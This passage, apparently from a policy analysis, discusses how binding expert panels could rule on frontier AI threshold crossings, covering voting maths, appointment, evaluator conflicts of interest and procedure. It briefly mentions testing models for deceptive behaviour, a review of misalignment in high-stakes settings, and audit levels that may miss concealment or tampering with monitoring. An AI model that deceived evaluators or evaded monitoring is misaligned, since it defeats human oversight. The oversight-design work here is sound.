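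All 27 member states got a seat, and 50 of the 60 experts come from the EU or its four neighbours. Despite the quotas, the panel includes the kind of people Zenner wanted, such as Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The list cannot show whether weaker candidates displaced better ones.

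National quotas do less harm on a panel of sixty than on a panel of three, because a large panel can give each task to the members who understand it. A treaty could therefore apply the quotas to the roster of eligible experts and require that the experts for each case be chosen from it on skill alone.

### How many experts, and with which skills?

One expert is cheaper and faster than several, and is probably enough where the panel only has to check a measurement. For harder questions a group has a statistical advantage. If three experts are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two are right is

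0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time. But if the experts always make the same mistakes, three are no more accurate than one. The table also includes a case in which the experts all give the same answer on half of the questions and judge the other half independently.

| Size of panel | Independent mistakes | Half and half | Identical mistakes |
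|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Three experts | 89.6% | 84.8% | 80% |
| Five experts | 94.2% | 87.1% | 80% |

In the halfway case, adding two experts to a panel of three improves its accuracy by about two percentage points. Keeping three members but reducing the share of questions on which they think alike from a half to a quarter would raise accuracy as much, to 87.2 per cent. Increasing independence is probably the more practical improvement in AI, where qualified people are scarce and likely to share blind spots. Many trained in the same few laboratories, and all of them may be relying on one set of tests run with the developer's tools. An appointing body should therefore look for people from different institutions and research traditions. Members could also write down their estimates before hearing anyone else's, and a second team could repeat the most important test.

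A panel needs knowledge of biology or computer security, machine learning, measurement and law, but giving each discipline a vote could make its rulings worse. Suppose a biologist is right 90 per cent of the time about whether a model helps a novice, while a lawyer and a statistician are each right 60 per cent of the time. If they vote independently, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time, because the other two sometimes outvote the biologist when the biologist is right. If the other two deferred to the biologist instead, the panel would in effect have one member.

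Everyone with a vote should be competent to answer the main question, and other specialists should advise. For a biological threshold, the voting members might be two biologists with different backgrounds and someone experienced in drawing out models' abilities. A cyber threshold would need security specialists instead of biologists. A statistician could explain what conclusions the test results support, and a lawyer could keep the panel within its instructions. The lawyer would need a vote only if the contract asks the panel to decide what the threshold means.

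### Votes and dissents

The Determinations Committees' 80 per cent rule makes sense for members whose motives others distrust, but it would be dangerous on an independent AI panel. Such a panel might have five experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently. If three votes are enough to find that a model has crossed a threshold, the panel misses about 6 per cent of real crossings and raises a false alarm for about 6 per cent of models that have not crossed. Requiring four votes, as the 80 per cent rule would, cuts false alarms to less than 1 per cent but raises missed crossings to 26 per cent.

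Changing the number of seats can also have unexpected effects when the voting threshold is high. Linklaters suggested adding three independent members to each Determinations Committee so that together they could block a decision, which needs 80 per cent of the vote. But its proposed numbers add up to a committee of 15, where the other 12 members would have exactly 80 per cent and could pass a decision without them. The three could block a decision on a committee of 14, because the other 11 members would have only 78.6 per cent.

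The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) argued that the EU's panel should be able to issue an alert by simple majority, partly because an alert has no automatic legal consequences. A binding panel should also use a simple majority, because the contract's standard of proof already reflects how much worse it is to miss a crossing than to raise a false alarm. Requiring a supermajority would shift the balance back in the developer's favour.

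Members should also vote on whether the probability of a crossing exceeds the level set in the contract, rather than on whether they believe the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose the contract requires a finding of a crossing when the probability is above 0.2, and three members estimate it at 0.15, 0.3 and 0.4. All three might say they don't believe the model has crossed the threshold, but two of them put the probability above 0.2, so a majority would find a crossing. The panel could also use the median estimate, which is 0.3 here. With an odd number of members, the median gives the same result as the majority vote, and it also shows how close the case was.

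Publishing dissents is harder, because dissenters can suffer for it. Some of the people Linklaters consulted said that committee members were reluctant to vote with a minority, since outsiders had accused previous dissenters of protecting their own trades. Linklaters thought that publishing both sides' reasons would help outsiders see that disagreement can be honest. Published reasons can also guide later decisions. The Ardagh reviewers got no help from earlier committee decisions because so little information had been published, and in April 2026 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) voted to consult on fuller explanations.

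An AI panel should publish a dissent's reasoning, after removing anything dangerous or confidential, but it could leave out the dissenter's name. A later panel would learn from the dissent which assumption to test first. The dissent would probably not help the losing party prove manifest error in an English court, because a dissent over a judgement call is evidence that specialists can differ.

### Who should do the appointing?

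The panel will rely heavily on whoever tests the model, so the choice of evaluator matters almost as much as the choice of panel. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding and most lenient evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated ones be assigned to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests licensing evaluators and paying them from a common industry fund, so that none depends on a single developer.

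Random assignment would stop a developer from choosing its own examiner, and Anthropic deserves credit for proposing a rule that would bind it too. The rating criterion is weaker, because a developer that redacts heavily, as Anthropic did with METR's report, also makes the evaluator's public reasoning look thinner. The agency should therefore rate the full, confidential version. The shortage of established evaluators is another problem, because a random draw between two organisations is a weak safeguard.

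No existing institution is an obvious choice to appoint an AI panel. The ICC has experience appointing experts and no stake in the result, but it would need advice on who understands frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute knows the field well, but it tests models itself, so it could be choosing the people who judge its own results. An association of developers would face the same suspicion as the Determinations Committees. National academies of science have the standing to assess researchers, but they seldom work quickly enough for a product launch.

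The best arrangement would be for academies from several countries to maintain a roster and decide who qualifies in each subject, and for a body like the ICC to draw three names at random from the relevant part of it within a day or two of a request. The academies should add names only on fixed dates, and never for a dispute that has already begun, as the European committee did for Ardagh. Members should serve one long term, because someone hoping for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides on it. One member of a developer's previous panel could return to judge its next model, which would preserve some knowledge of the company's systems without giving it the same three judges every time.

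The parties should be allowed to strike few names from the roster, if any. If the roster had nine names and each party could strike three, the parties would in effect choose the panel themselves. The roster may not be much longer than that at first because the best people in the field, as Zenner notes, often have links to industry through research grants, testing contracts or policy work.

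## Which conflict-of-interest rules could work when so many experts have ties to AI companies?

English law does little to stop someone with ties to one side from acting as an expert. An arbitrator has to step down if a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, the test the House of Lords set in *Porter v Magill* (2001). Courts apply the same test to adjudicators, and it doesn't require proof of actual bias. But in *Macro v Thompson*, a dispute from the 1990s over the value of shares in family companies, Mr Justice Robert Walker held that a party attacking an expert's valuation must show actual partiality. He reasoned that auditors, architects and actuaries often have long relationships with one side, so if appearances were enough to disqualify them, they could never decide such disputes, however scrupulous they were.

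The Commercial Court took the same approach in *Bernhard Schulte v Nile Holdings* (2004). *Owen Pell v Bindi* (2008) is less clear. Brewer Consulting reports that the expert in that case awarded a builder about £53,000 after meeting each side separately and disregarding a letter that arrived late. Judge Frances Kirkham found no evidence of actual bias, then also applied the *Porter* test and found no appearance of bias, so she did not have to decide whether appearance alone would have been enough.

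Walker's reasoning makes sense when the parties have knowingly chosen the company's own auditor, but it is much less convincing when a panel judges an AI model on which other people's safety depends. A finding about a model's abilities is usually a matter of judgement, so a member who leaned towards the developer would leave no evidence of it. An AI contract should therefore expressly adopt the *Porter* test. It also needs more specific rules, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a former employer or an old friend creates a real possibility of bias.

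### What arbitrators and auditors have to do

The International Bar Association's guidelines on conflicts of interest, revised in 2024, sort an arbitrator's ties into coloured lists. Arbitrators and courts often consult the guidelines, which are not law.

| List | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-waivable red | The arbitrator cannot serve | A significant financial interest in a party |
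| Waivable red | The arbitrator can serve only if every party knows the facts and expressly agrees | Shares in a party that is privately held |
| Orange | The arbitrator must disclose the tie, and parties accept it if they do not object within 30 days | Two or more appointments by the same party in three years |
| Green | No disclosure is necessary | A general opinion, published earlier, on a legal issue in the case |

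Two features of the International Bar Association's conflict-of-interest lists for arbitrators would cause problems in AI. First, the parties can waive many conflicts, which protects nobody when both parties want a model released. An AI contract should therefore require the appointing body to consent to any waiver too. Second, the lists are less strict about shares in listed companies than in private ones. If Anthropic completes its planned stock market listing, a modest shareholding in the company could move from the waivable red list to the green list, even though its owner would still profit from a favourable ruling.

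A tie can also arise after someone is appointed. In *Halliburton v Chubb* (2020), Halliburton had paid to settle claims over the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion and wanted its insurer, Chubb, to reimburse it. The High Court appointed Kenneth Rokison to chair the arbitration tribunal. He then accepted two more appointments arising from the same disaster, one of them from Chubb, without telling Halliburton. Chubb might therefore have argued the issues before him and learned his views on them without Halliburton present.

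The Supreme Court held that arbitrators have a legal duty to disclose such facts throughout the case, and that Rokison had breached it. But it did not remove him, partly because the law had been unclear at the time and nobody suggested he had acted in bad faith. The Arbitration Act 2025 has since put the duty into statute for arbitrators but not for experts, so an AI contract has to impose it on experts itself.

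Repeat work can be a problem even when each appointment is harmless. In *Eurocom*, the case about the false list of conflicts, RICS nominated Anthony Bingham as adjudicator, and Eurocom's representative worked for Knowles, a claims consultancy. Bingham was also the arbitrator in a dispute between Knowles and Cofely, an engineering company. The *Eurocom* judgment prompted Cofely to ask how often Bingham and Knowles had dealt with each other. Over three years, 18 per cent of Bingham's appointments and 25 per cent of his income as an arbitrator and adjudicator had come from cases involving Knowles. In *Cofely v Bingham* (2016), the High Court found that these figures, together with his defensive response to Cofely's questions, raised a real possibility of apparent bias.

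Financial auditors face stricter rules than arbitrators because investors who never chose the auditor rely on the accounts. In the United States, the people working on an audit and their immediate families may not own shares in the client. The lead partner must step down from the audit after five years, and the firm loses its independence if a member of the audit team takes a senior financial reporting job at the client within a year. An auditor may buy the client's products as an ordinary customer but may not go into business with the client. The public has a similar interest in an AI ruling, so these rules are a better starting point than the arbitration lists.

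### How close evaluators are to developers

AI evaluators would find many of the auditors' rules hard to meet. METR, which investigated Anthropic's research this autumn, has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under an accountant's standard of independence.

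Gyges wrote after Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot expel its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access. METR also has only about 35 employees and accepts free tokens, possibly worth millions of dollars, from AI companies.

The argument about donations is more complicated. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded both the organisation METR split off from and a RAND Corporation programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR all along but admits being unable to prove it.

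METR has serious safeguards against conflicts of interest. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove. Its donors include several foundations with no obvious stake in an AI company, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it need not depend on any single grant. But a ban on donations from employees does not cover outside investors, who may own far more of a company than its employees do.

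Anthropic has also reduced its power to block METR's findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it removed nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has no such veto over the METR team now working in its offices. METR's November review was less reassuring than Anthropic's public report, which counts against the charge that METR is lenient towards its friends. Outsiders still cannot tell whether evaluators with fewer friends at Anthropic would have been harsher.

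Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a broader version of the complaint. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, has urged developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman traces how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support many of the evaluators, and how staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One evaluator's chief executive had previously advised OpenAI and directed AI grants at a philanthropic organisation. Under its own policy, METR considers whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust an assessment materially less after seeing every conflict in full. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining oil companies in place of AI companies when applying this test.

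Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, raises the old problem of a company paying its own examiner. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly because the pooled or government funding it thinks would be better does not exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

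Four weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that an evaluator should, among other things, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole may meet the condition on financial dependence. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion reached Accenture as fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, could depend heavily on the contract, so a fee limit should apply to the unit that does the evaluation as well as to the whole firm.

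Accenture's other ties to Anthropic would disqualify it as the company's auditor. Its use of Claude Code might count as an ordinary purchase, but the two companies also agreed to co-invest in a centre inside Accenture that designs and sells products based on Claude. American audit rules would treat that as a business venture with the client. Accenture may still be a useful tester for Anthropic to hire, but it should not supply members of a panel that rules on Anthropic's models.

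Experts also change employers quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, credits 13 writers and five advisers. By the day it was published, six of the 18 had changed employers. One writer had joined Anthropic, one adviser had joined OpenAI, two writers had joined Coefficient Giving, and another writer worked for a California state agency. The report discloses these moves, and changing jobs is not improper. But if panel members declared their interests only when they joined a roster, their declarations would soon be out of date.

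### Two sets of rules written for AI

Article 68 of the EU AI Act, which *Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* reproduces, already sets conflict-of-interest rules for the EU's scientific panel. Experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and they may not take instructions from anyone. Each must publish a declaration of interests, and the AI Office must actively manage conflicts.

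The article does not define "independence", and a literal reading could exclude almost everyone because so many companies and universities provide AI systems. The Commission has read it more loosely. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation has tested OpenAI's models, both have seats. This looser reading is tolerable for an advisory body, but a panel that makes binding decisions would need rules, settled before a case starts, on whether a former job or a testing contract disqualifies someone. Otherwise the losing side will raise the question afterwards.

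Brundage and colleagues propose more specific rules for auditing frontier developers. A lead auditor could not hold direct equity in the company being audited and would have to disclose indirect interests, such as an index fund that owns its shares. Others on the team could hold equity if they disclosed it. People moving between auditors and developers, in either direction, would have to wait for a cooling-off period. A public register would list affiliations and financial stakes, and payment could not depend on the audit's result.

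Brundage and colleagues also discuss limiting how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Other professions typically set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent. A firm that earned equal fees from each client would need at least seven clients to stay under 15 per cent and eleven to stay under 10. A specialist evaluator could hardly find eleven frontier developers, so they suggest that the limit may have to be higher. The common industry fund that Anthropic proposed in June would avoid the problem. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026, but the industry appears to be behind schedule, judging by Anthropic's contract with Accenture.

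Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have an interest in rules that let them qualify, so the exception for team members with equity deserves close examination. But few other people know enough to write the rules.

### Which ties should disqualify a panel member?

The table proposes a rule for each kind of tie that a voting member of a binding panel might have. The waiting periods are judgements rather than findings.

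| Tie | Proposed rule | Expertise lost |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Bar anyone with shares or options in the developer or a direct rival; disclose index funds | Many former employees, until they can sell |
| Fees | Bar anyone the developer has paid in the past two years | Consultants who have tested recent models |
| Free computing | Disclose the amount; bar anyone whose other research depends on it | Some academics and non-profit researchers |
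| Job prospects | Wait two years after leaving a developer, and one year after a case before joining one | People who know the latest methods, and people who want to keep their options open |
| Friendships | Bar partners, close relatives and housemates of the developer's staff; disclose close friends | Possibly many people in San Francisco |
| Public positions | Disclose; bar anyone who has said how this case should end | Very few |
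| Work for a rival | Apply the same rules as for work for the developer | Most recent industry staff |
| Government interests | Bar officials of any agency that is a party or has a stake in the result; disclose public grants | Some staff of public testing institutes |

The rule on equity should be the firmest because equity's effect is easy to measure. At $74, the middle of Anthropic's expected price range, 10,000 shares are worth $740,000. A ruling that moved the price by 5 per cent would change the value of those shares by $37,000, which could easily exceed the expert's fee for deciding the case. Brundage and colleagues point out that people who leave a private company often cannot sell their shares at short notice. A firm rule is hard on these people, but they can advise the panel instead of voting.

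Free computing is easy to overlook as a conflict of interest because nobody receives cash. A panel needs access to the developer's model to test it and shouldn't have to pay for that access. But if an evaluator also uses free tokens for its other research, the developer could withdraw them after an unwelcome ruling and set that research back by months. The common fund could buy the computing for that other research at list price. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* raises the same concern about money, warning that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on the companies they assess.

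A waiting period after a case matters as much as one before it, because a developer can reward a helpful panel member with a job. Panels would have to pay well enough for people to accept the restriction. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top laboratories, so a non-profit can pay that well, though it has no shares to offer.

Friendships are harder to regulate. The Long Term Future Fund, a small fund that makes grants within a close-knit community, faced the same problem. Its draft policy, *Request for Feedback*, makes few people withdraw and relies on wide disclosure instead. It requires disclosure of any romantic relationship with an applicant that is current or ended less than a year ago. A binding panel should go further and bar romantic partners, but barring every friend would penalize people for having worked in the field. Members could give the appointing body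 the details in confidence, and the public register could state only that a friendship exists.

Opponents of an evaluator often attack its beliefs as well as its finances. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports criticism of some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on AI risk. An expert who thinks AI may be catastrophic could be too quick to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, and one who thinks the danger is hype could be too slow. Excluding both would leave mainly people who have not thought about the subject or have not said what they think. The 2024 arbitration guidelines sensibly treat a general opinion as harmless but call for disclosure of public advocacy about the case itself.

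Common funding needs a separate rule because panel members whose employers all rely on one donor are more likely to make the same mistakes, even if the donor never contacts them. The appointing body should therefore choose at most one member of a three-person panel from organisations that share a major funder. This answers much of Bak-Coleman's objection without disqualifying everyone in the network.

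Governments have interests too. They buy AI systems, promote their national companies and sometimes want a reason to block a release. METR receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a contract with the European AI Office. Ties to industry can also become a political liability. The US government's AI testing centre chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director and forced him out within days, according to press reports cited by Insurance Journal (2026). The article gives no reason for his removal, so we cannot conclude that his old job was the cause. But even if panel members declare their interests, the panel is not independent of the government if an official can dismiss them at will.

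The contract must also specify what happens when someone discovers an undisclosed tie after the determination. Under *Veba*, any material departure from the instructions can invalidate a determination, so a member who forgot to disclose a friendship might invalidate one that took months of testing. The contract should allow this only if the tie would have barred the member from serving. For a lesser omission, the appointing body could remove the member from the roster. A party that knew about a tie and didn't raise it should lose the right to object. Otherwise, it could wait and object only if the determination went against it.

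### What a strict rule costs

Bars add up quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a roster has 60 qualified experts. Of these, 30 per cent hold equity in a developer, 25 per cent have recently done paid work for one, 25 per cent left one in the past two years, and 30 per cent have close friends at one. If these ties are unrelated to one another, the number with none of them is

60 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.7 ≈ 17

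If a third of the 17 are biologists, a biology panel has five or six candidates, some of whom will be busy. Requiring experts to disclose friendships, rather than excluding those who have them, raises the total from 17 to 24. The loss is smaller if the same people tend to have all four ties, which seems likely. With complete overlap, 42 experts would remain. An appointing body should therefore count its candidates before it adopts a rule, since the same rule could leave enough experts in cybersecurity but too few in biology.

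A small pool matters less if the remaining experts are just as good, but they may not be. Suppose there are three possible panels, again with invented figures, each with three members who judge independently and decide by majority. Members of the first panel have industry ties and are highly skilled but reluctant to find against a developer. Each recognises a real crossing 65 per cent of the time and correctly clears a model 95 per cent of the time. Members of the second have no ties, and each is right 70 per cent of the time in both situations. Members of the third also have no ties, but people with ties explain the technology to them without voting, which raises each member's accuracy to 80 per cent.

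| Panel | Real crossings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with ties | 28% | 1% |
| Experts without ties | 22% | 22% |
| Experts without ties, advised by people with ties | 10% | 10% |

Excluding the experts with ties reduces missed crossings only slightly and greatly increases false alarms. If half of the models referred have crossed the threshold and a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the first two panels do almost equally badly, while the third panel's mistakes do about half as much harm. This result assumes that advice helps more than it misleads, which the panel can make more likely by inviting a second adviser who has worked for a rival.

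Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for recent employees of AI companies, who could work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. They acknowledge that a lead auditor might become a front for a subcontractor who does all the work, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. Each panel member should likewise write down their own reasons before voting. If those reasons merely repeat the adviser's notes, the separation has failed.

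In some cases, too few experts will still be eligible to vote. Coefficient Giving handles conflicts among its grant-makers on a sliding scale, from disclosure to full withdrawal, and considers whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. That flexibility is sensible for a funder, but in a binding process it would make the standard weakest in the subjects with the fewest independent experts. An AI panel could limit exceptions to cases where the appointing body has searched abroad and in universities, published its reasons and kept members with ties in the minority. It should never make an exception for anyone who holds equity in the developer.

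Exceptions should also expire, because the shortage of experts without ties need not be permanent. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, including doctoral students, who already have many of the necessary skills. Developers and governments could pay for that training through the common fund. The appointing body could tighten its rules each year as more qualified people without ties become available.

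## How should the procedure run, from the request to the ruling and after?

A panel of good experts is useless until someone brings it a case, and OpenAI and Microsoft's AGI panel probably never received one. Cases need several routes to a safety panel, because the developer knows the most about its model but often has the least reason to request a ruling.

### Who may ask for a ruling?

| Who asks | What they may know | How they could misuse a request | Proposed right |
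|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Almost everything | Asking early, while evidence is thin, to get a clearance | May ask at any time, and must ask when a model comes close to the threshold |
| Counterparty, such as an investor or insurer | Whatever its contract lets it see | Gaining leverage in a negotiation | May ask if it has evidence |
| Regulator | Incident reports and intelligence | Putting political pressure on a company | May ask if it gives reasons |
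| Evaluator | Test results | Creating work for itself | May ask, but may not then test the model for the panel |
| Whistleblower | Internal facts that outsiders cannot see | Pursuing a grievance | May send evidence in confidence to the appointing body, which can start a case |
| Rival developer | How similar models behave | Delaying a competitor | May send evidence but not start a case |

The most reliable trigger is a test result, because it does not depend on anyone's willingness to complain. A contract could oblige the developer to refer any model that completes, say, 28 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack. The other routes would then cover models that the developer failed to test or report.

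A whistleblower may be the only person who can reveal that a company kept its highest test score from the panel. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, points out that protection against retaliation is only as enforceable as the definition of what employees may report. The blueprint protects reports of "severe risks" without defining the term. A contract can be more exact by protecting any disclosure of evidence on a question the panel has power to decide. Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for people who reveal hidden computing power. Any bounty in the contract should depend on whether the evidence is accurate, not on how the panel rules.

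Requests from rivals need stricter screening, because a request may freeze a competitor's release. A filing fee would not deter them, since a rival that stood to gain $50 million from a two-month delay would pay $100,000 to get it. The appointing body should instead ask one roster member, who will not sit on the case, to read each request within three days and decide whether the evidence, if true, shows a realistic chance that the model has crossed the threshold. The release would stay on schedule until the request passed, and nobody could make a second request about the same model on the same evidence.

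A rival might still persuade a friendly customer to make a request on its behalf, so anyone who makes a request should have to declare who suggested it and who is paying for it. A false answer would end the case, much as Eurocom lost its award because of the false list of conflicts.

### What may the panel demand?

The panel should be able to demand four kinds of evidence. It needs access to unreleased models, because a company's best model may be one that only its staff use. It needs internal usage data to see how much research AI already does, which matters for a threshold about the pace of progress. It needs interviews with staff, which can reveal that they do not follow the written testing procedure. It also needs to run its own tests, so that it does not have to rely on results the developer selects.

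A contract has to list these powers because no standard set exists. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it said embedded evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow the company's decisions and speak to employees. It also said there were no standards yet for what information such evaluators should have or how they should report it.

Developers can reasonably worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure testing environments, monitored devices and "clean teams", an arrangement used in company mergers. Members of a clean team see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict. A secure environment should also protect the panel by preventing the developer from watching the tests and training its next model on them. If the developer thinks a demand is excessive, someone outside the panel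 should settle the dispute within two days.

How much access the panel needs depends on how sure it has to be. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The costs are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Duration and cost | Typical access | What it can miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to find; any deliberate concealment | Already |
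| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training logs; computing records; interviews across the company | Undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
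| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A binding panel could accept level 1 for a finding that a model has crossed a threshold, but it should require level 2 for a finding that it has not. One sound demonstration proves that a model has an ability, while a failed search is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

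Even level 2 depends on the company not actively deceiving the auditors. That is harder to accept when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them. Until level 3 is practical, the panel could clear a model for use on the developer's own servers without clearing the release of its weights.

### When the developer withholds evidence

In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty socket. The goldsmith did not produce the stones in court, so the judge told the jury to presume they were of the finest quality and to set the damages accordingly. This is an adverse inference, in which the person deciding a case counts missing evidence against the party withholding it.

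How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent developers refuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that the panel initially puts the probability of a crossing at 15 per cent, and that developers whose models have crossed would refuse to hand over certain logs 40 per cent of the time. If other developers would refuse 10 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the probability to

(0.15 × 0.4) / (0.15 × 0.4 + 0.85 × 0.1) ≈ 0.41

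But if other developers would refuse 30 per cent of the time, because the logs contain trade secrets, the probability rises only to 0.19. With a cut-off of 0.2, the same refusal leads to a finding of a crossing only in the first case. Secure access therefore strengthens adverse inference, because a developer that can show its logs without risking a leak has fewer innocent reasons to refuse.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite financial auditing standards as precedent. Those standards are milder, since an auditor who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, but does not conclude that the accounts are false. A panel that has to answer yes or no needs a stronger rule than this.

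A developer that withholds evidence listed in the contract can automatically lose. If it refuses anything else the panel asks for, the panel should weigh its reason. Privacy law may protect some records, and export controls may prevent foreign panel members from seeing others, in which case a member who is allowed to see them can report to the rest. Any inference the panel draws from missing evidence should be limited to what that evidence could have shown. If a developer withholds staffing records, for example, the panel might infer a lot about the pace of research but should infer nothing about biology.

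### How long should it take?

METR's investigation at Anthropic took eleven weeks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks, or about one every 12 days. At that rate, a 60-day procedure for each model would mean about five cases running at once. Full reviews therefore have to be reserved for substantially new models, with a shorter check for updates.

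A 60-day procedure might run as follows.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Someone makes a request |
| 3 | The request passes the filter, and the standstill begins |
| 5 | The appointing body names the panel |
| 10 | The developer provides the model, records and access to staff |
| 21 | The panel gives a provisional ruling |
| 45 | The parties receive the draft findings |
| 50 | The parties send corrections and objections |
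| 60 | The panel gives its final ruling |

This leaves five weeks for the main investigation. METR used about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Five or six people could do as much in five weeks if the work divided neatly, but it probably would not, because some tests depend on the results of others. Evaluators already embedded in the company could save time because they would know its systems, but they would have to meet the panel's conflict-of-interest rules.

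Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay only the use of a new model to build the next one, not the new model's release to customers. If that wait applied anyway, a 60-day panel procedure about AI research could run within it without adding delay. But BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen later. A 14-day wait would end a week before even the provisional ruling.

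### What may the developer do in the meantime?

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model without penalty if the government evaluator lacked the staff or hardware to finish the required evaluation by the deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay. But Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when the evaluator was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

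| Rule while the panel works | If the model has not crossed the threshold | If it has |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may proceed | No delay | The model may be in wide use before the ruling |
| Standstill until the panel rules | Delay with no fixed end | No release until the panel has ruled |
| Standstill of 60 days, one extension of 30 days, then release only with the safeguards a crossing would require | Up to 90 days' delay, then unnecessary safeguards until the ruling | Safeguards are in place from the first day of release |

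The last rule is the best of the three because it gives the developer a final date without rewarding the developer when the panel is slow, and it delays the release further only if the required safeguards do not yet exist. The countdown to that date should pause while the panel is waiting for evidence from the developer. If the panel is late, its members should lose part of their fee.

A standstill should cover only the disputed step. In a dispute about biological weapons, the developer would hold back the release but could keep using the model for safety research. In a dispute about automated research, the danger arises inside the company, so the developer would have to stop using the model to build its successor, even if no customer ever used the model.

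The evidence needed to start a standstill can be weaker than the evidence needed for a final ruling. The earlier formula still applies, so the panel acts if the probability of a crossing exceeds C1 / (C1 + C2). Suppose, using invented figures, that a needless delay costs $10 million a day for 60 days, or $600 million, and that releasing a model that has crossed the threshold would cause expected harm of $30 billion. The cut-off is 0.6 / 30.6, or about 2 per cent. With a cut-off this low, the person filtering requests should ask for evidence of a realistic chance of a crossing, not proof.

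### Restrict now, argue later

The "pay now, argue later" rule works in construction disputes because a later tribunal can order the winner to repay the money. For AI, the rule should be "restrict now, argue later". If the panel provisionally rules that the model has crossed the threshold, the restrictions take effect at once and remain while the developer argues before the panel and then in court. If a court sets the final ruling aside, the restrictions continue for up to 60 days while a new panel decides.

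A clearance should take effect more slowly. The developer could first offer the model to a limited group through its own servers, where it can withdraw access, and wait another 30 days before publishing any weights. This would give others time to present new evidence while the developer could still act on it.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court and make its case before it could block a model. Critics said that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The requirement would protect developers against arbitrary orders, a real concern after the government's treatment of Fable 5. A neutral panel with a published threshold would also protect them, without leaving the model in use during a lawsuit.

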